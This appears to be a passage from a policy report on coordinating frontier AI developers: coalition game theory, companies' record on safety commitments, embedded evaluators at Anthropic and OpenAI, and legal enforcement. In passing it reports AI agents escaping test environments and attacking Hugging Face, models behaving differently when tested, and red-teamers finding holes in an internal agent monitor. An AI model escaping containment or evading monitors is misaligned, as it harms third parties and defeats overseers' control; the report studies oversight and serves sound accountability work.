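With no treaty, each of the ten countries gets a payoff of 9.5. If all ten join, each gets 50. If only three join, members get 11.5 and outsiders get 15.5. A fourth country would get only 14 by joining, so it stays out. A member that left the other two would still get 11.5, so no member gains by leaving. The coalition therefore stops at three and achieves only about 12 percent of the possible gain. Staying outside becomes more attractive as members do more, because outsiders share the benefits.

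The record so far fits Barrett's result. Twenty companies have joined the Seoul commitments, which let each company set its own limit. The two companies that have delayed models did so separately.

Some of Barrett's assumptions fail for AI in ways that make agreement harder. A tonne of carbon dioxide that Norway cuts stays cut whatever Brazil does, but if OpenAI withholds a model that can coach novices through making a pathogen, one open-weight release with the same ability can undo the benefit completely. Barrett also assumes that countries can see whether others comply, which AI developers often can't. And a developer outside the agreement can take the members' customers while benefiting from safety precautions it doesn't share.

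Other differences from Barrett's model also make an agreement more workable. AI developers are not identical, as the countries in his model are. In Epoch AI's data, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, so a few companies largely decide when a new ability first appears. Part of the benefit of restraint is also private, because a developer that keeps its own agents from escaping protects itself first, even if no other developer does the same. Finally, governments can link the agreement to something outsiders want. Barrett's later work showed how trade restrictions against non-members helped sustain the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and governments could use access to chips in a similar way.

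### The case for a small coalition of leaders

An agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would cover most of the companies likely to reach a dangerous ability first. It would reduce the chance of a loss-of-control accident in the most capable systems for as long as the three stayed ahead, whatever Moonshot did. It would protect against misuse only until an open-weight model caught up, so its value there would depend on what other people did in the meantime.

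AISI treats the gap as advance notice of when an ability will become available without protections. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattack. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model could have similar abilities between January and April 2027. Companies that run hospitals, banks and power grids could use those months to find and repair their weakest software, perhaps using Astra. For biology, the equivalent work would include screening orders for synthetic DNA and stocking protective equipment, but much of that work takes longer than seven months.

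A coalition of three would also have trouble as its lead over outsiders ran out. Each member would have the strongest reason to leave just when the agreement mattered most, and might not wait to see whether the others did. A rule agreed in advance could reduce this risk. Members might hold a limit while the nearest outsider was more than three months behind on the relevant test, and renegotiate when it came closer. Open-weight models make this rule easier to administer, since an evaluator can download each new one and measure the gap within days. Closed Chinese models are harder to test in full, so they could narrow the lead without the members knowing.

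The coalition would have to decide early how to treat China. A group that limits only its own models, publishes its tests and lets any developer join would be harder to dismiss as a Cold War plan. If it also lobbies to keep chips from everyone outside, it may gain several months of lead but lose its best chance of persuading Chinese developers to join, which would reduce the lead it needs.

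## Do developers keep the commitments they make, and who checks?

Even a small coalition of leading developers would depend on each member keeping its promises. Companies have made public safety promises since 2023, but most of the evidence on whether they kept them comes from what they chose to publish about themselves.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The most systematic study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers the eight promises that companies made to the Biden administration. The team turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met them by the end of 2024. For the promise on risks to society, for example, they checked separately whether each company empowered its trust and safety teams, advanced safety research, advanced privacy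 and protected children. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
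| 13% | Apple |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and eleven scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from insiders. This weakness is worrying because a thief who runs a stolen copy of a model can ignore all the developer's other safeguards.

But the study measures disclosure more than behaviour. It used only what companies had published, so a company that protects its model weights very well gets a zero if it hasn't published how. Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Companies that don't make images or audio automatically passed the watermarking indicators. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

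The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged about 40 percent. Part of that gap exists because companies like Palantir have little to disclose about how they protect a frontier model.

Companies were also much better at keeping promises that benefited them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. None of the 30 indicators covers holding back a model, because the companies never promised to do that. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a company would keep such a promise.

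### The Seoul deadline

Outsiders could check whether the Seoul signatories met their February 2025 deadline for publishing safety frameworks. Later that year, METR compared policies from twelve of the twenty signatories. The other eight, including Mistral and all three Chinese signatories, had no policy that METR counted.

xAI met the deadline only in a technical sense. It published a draft in February 2025 that applied to unspecified future models, and promised a final version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that the new date had passed, and xAI published the final version in August. The Seoul text has no penalty for being late, or for never publishing at all.

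### Two accusations and the companies' answers

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter released by the campaign group PauseAI. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Google had called the first version "experimental". The Seoul commitments call for openness but don't specify how soon after a release.

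In February 2026, Fortune reported a more serious accusation against OpenAI, made by the Midas Project. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards to keep a model at that level from acting against its developer's intentions, but OpenAI released it without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model also had "long-range autonomy", which its tests suggested this model lacked.

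OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests, and it explained the ambiguity only when it had a model to release. Its reading may be what it always intended, but a rival relying on its threshold would want someone else to do at least one of those three jobs.

### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside testers mostly saw a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. It notes that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught the incident. Some risks also depend more on the company than on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every internal use. And a model may behave well because it can tell it is being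 tested.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can watch a model take shape. Amodei compared the role to that of bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, and called it "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", in a passage quoted by Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, six days after Amodei's essay. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to spend at least $1 billion on this kind of work over five years. Accenture's staff will try to provoke bad behaviour from models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic admits there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying them.

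METR followed on 15 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, six METR employees got company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access to its internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that METR will publish its risk assessments, that SecureBio is also an evaluator, and that Hugging Face is in early talks. Anthropic says evaluators should be expert and independent, and should not own shares in the company.

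Gyges doesn't think METR passes the independence test. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An auditor who had lived with or dated members of a client's accounting staff would have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there.

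### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its first big report from inside Anthropic. METR estimated how much faster the company was improving its models now that AI was doing so much of the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October, so most of it took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access. METR interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models.

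The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

Inside access changed this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise steady pace. The data no longer fit that interpretation once the unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it a little less likely that their expectations biased the result.

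The estimate is still very uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the truth were nearer 1.3 or 3. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The index covers tasks where success is easy to define, and many of Anthropic's models now get close to full marks on its benchmarks. METR guesses that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

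Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the report, and it redacted heavily, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Its stated reason was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still share its main conclusions and list what was missing.

That is a sensible reason, but it causes a problem for any agreement between rivals. Other developers have the greatest need to know whether Anthropic is keeping its side of a deal, but they are also the people Anthropic most wants to hide the evidence from. They would have to trust METR's assessment, so METR's independence matters more than it would if everyone could read the data.

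The episode that best supports Gyges is METR's planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, whereas a bank can't stop its supervisor from examining part of its books. The division of computing power was one of the measures that Anthropic had planned in September to let embedded evaluators monitor.

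On the other hand, METR behaved independently despite having good reasons not to. It disclosed the dropped check and published an uncomfortable finding about the company that had given it access. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

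### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated research is a doubling in the speed of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below that threshold.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

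METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but METR thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the threshold already. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concludes that Anthropic had crossed it by November. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review and hadn't seen the unredacted report. In its November filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

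"Not yet by a factor of 2" was probably a fair summary of a central estimate just below two, but it left out how close to two the estimate was and how uncertain. Reaching the threshold is supposed to trigger extra logging and checking of Anthropic's critical development work, so the date it is reached matters. With a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, no evaluator could say for sure whether the company had reached it. The answer also depends on whether you count only the acceleration caused by AI. If AI caused 80 percent of it, AI alone raised the pace from 1 to only about 1.7, and a company that wanted to could argue that this falls short of doubling.

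Developers that share a threshold would need a rule for such cases. For instance, the extra duties could begin once an outside evaluator finds it plausible that a model has crossed the threshold. Under that rule, Anthropic's extra duties would have applied to its July models.

METR had already disagreed with Anthropic on this subject in May, when it found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. An outsider with access did catch the weak argument, but months after Anthropic had acted on it.

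### OpenAI's narrower version

In September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Group | What it examines at OpenAI | Team or length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, and whether anyone would notice | Six people, four months |
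| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Six weeks |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; later, its monitoring | Not announced |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Not announced |

The four groups can get unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring records when their task requires it. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described this as deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the access falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk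 to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also limit what Apollo can publish. For example, if an engineer mentioned in conversation that some monitors were off for a weekend, Apollo could report this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, perhaps from the logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it can't ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

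OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz is glad of the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he doesn't think it meets Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge.

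Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. That right has already been useful. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that the narrowed terms might leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models could act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Readers who know this won't assume there were no problems just because Apollo found none.

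Even limited access can reveal problems. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI trying to get past the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected the live system, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR hasn't verified this.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI haven't announced anything comparable. The Accord requires them to hire auditors, but the auditors' access depends on their contracts. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which could make it well placed to judge between them. But it measured the speed of progress at Anthropic and is looking for misbehaviour at OpenAI, so it can't yet compare the two companies on a common measure.

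### When a promise becomes a legal duty

If an evaluator finds that a company has broken a promise, the most it can do is publish the finding, and only with the company's permission, but a law can add a penalty. The table shows the situation as of early December 2026. The details of the federal proposals come from Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Law or proposal | Status | What it requires | Can the government block a model? |
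|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar duties; report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Yes, by restricting access to the EU market |
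| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Proposal in Congress | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposal in Congress | Government approval before releasing an advanced model | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Admit government evaluators; accept liability for a model's unintended actions against others | Yes |

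Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its published framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework, and from punishing employees in safety roles who report a serious danger. But it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

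Unfortunately, this approach also gives developers a reason to make their next frameworks vague, because violations of a precise framework are easier to prove. OpenAI would have been in much more trouble over GPT-5.3-Codex if its policy had plainly required the disputed safeguards instead of being ambiguous.

The fines are also small. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005 percent of a year's sales, and RAISE caps fines at $3 million for repeat violations. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same developer, that would be $600 million, enough to change a decision about a release date. The Commission can also run its own evaluations of a model instead of relying on the company's tests.

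These powers may soon be tested for the first time. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because their agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research, which would leave the Commission without authority over such tests. If they are right, the law would not cover the stage of development in which the Hugging Face attack began.

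None of the three federal proposals is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for because it would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next one.

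### Does checking attract signatories or put them off?

A developer that fears being cheated should welcome checks on its rivals. In the participation model's invented example, a developer that put the chance of severe harm at 20 percent stayed out if it thought its rivals were only 40 percent likely to comply, because joining would leave it 8 units worse off. If evaluators raised that confidence to 70 percent, joining would leave it 16 units better off, so it could accept a fair amount of inconvenience from being evaluated itself.

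Checks should deter companies that want the publicity of signing but don't intend to change their plans. Although losing any one of those signatures may not matter much, the White House study suggests that unchecked signatories still do some of what they promise, so an agreement with demanding checks and three members could achieve less than a loose one with twenty. Meta is a difficult case because it refused the Code, which came with a regulator, but signed the Accord, which didn't. Nobody outside the company can say how much the checks affected that choice, but Meta is too close to the frontier for other developers to ignore its absence.

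Checking can also deter honest companies if the first one to allow it faces bad publicity and political pressure. Anthropic gave METR access, and AP (2026) reported that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, under a headline that contrasted this with its calls for a slowdown. According to NPR, the report led to calls for new regulation, and Mowshowitz supported a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Google, Meta and xAI may be accelerating just as quickly, but they got no such headline because nobody had measured them. An executive at one of those companies could reasonably conclude that keeping evaluators out is safer.

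Some of this deterrent comes from how the checks work now. A company would risk less if evaluators told its rivals only whether it was over an agreed limit. It would also risk less if every developer had to admit evaluators, as Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic's 1.9 would then appear beside figures for Google and xAI, and might not look so bad.
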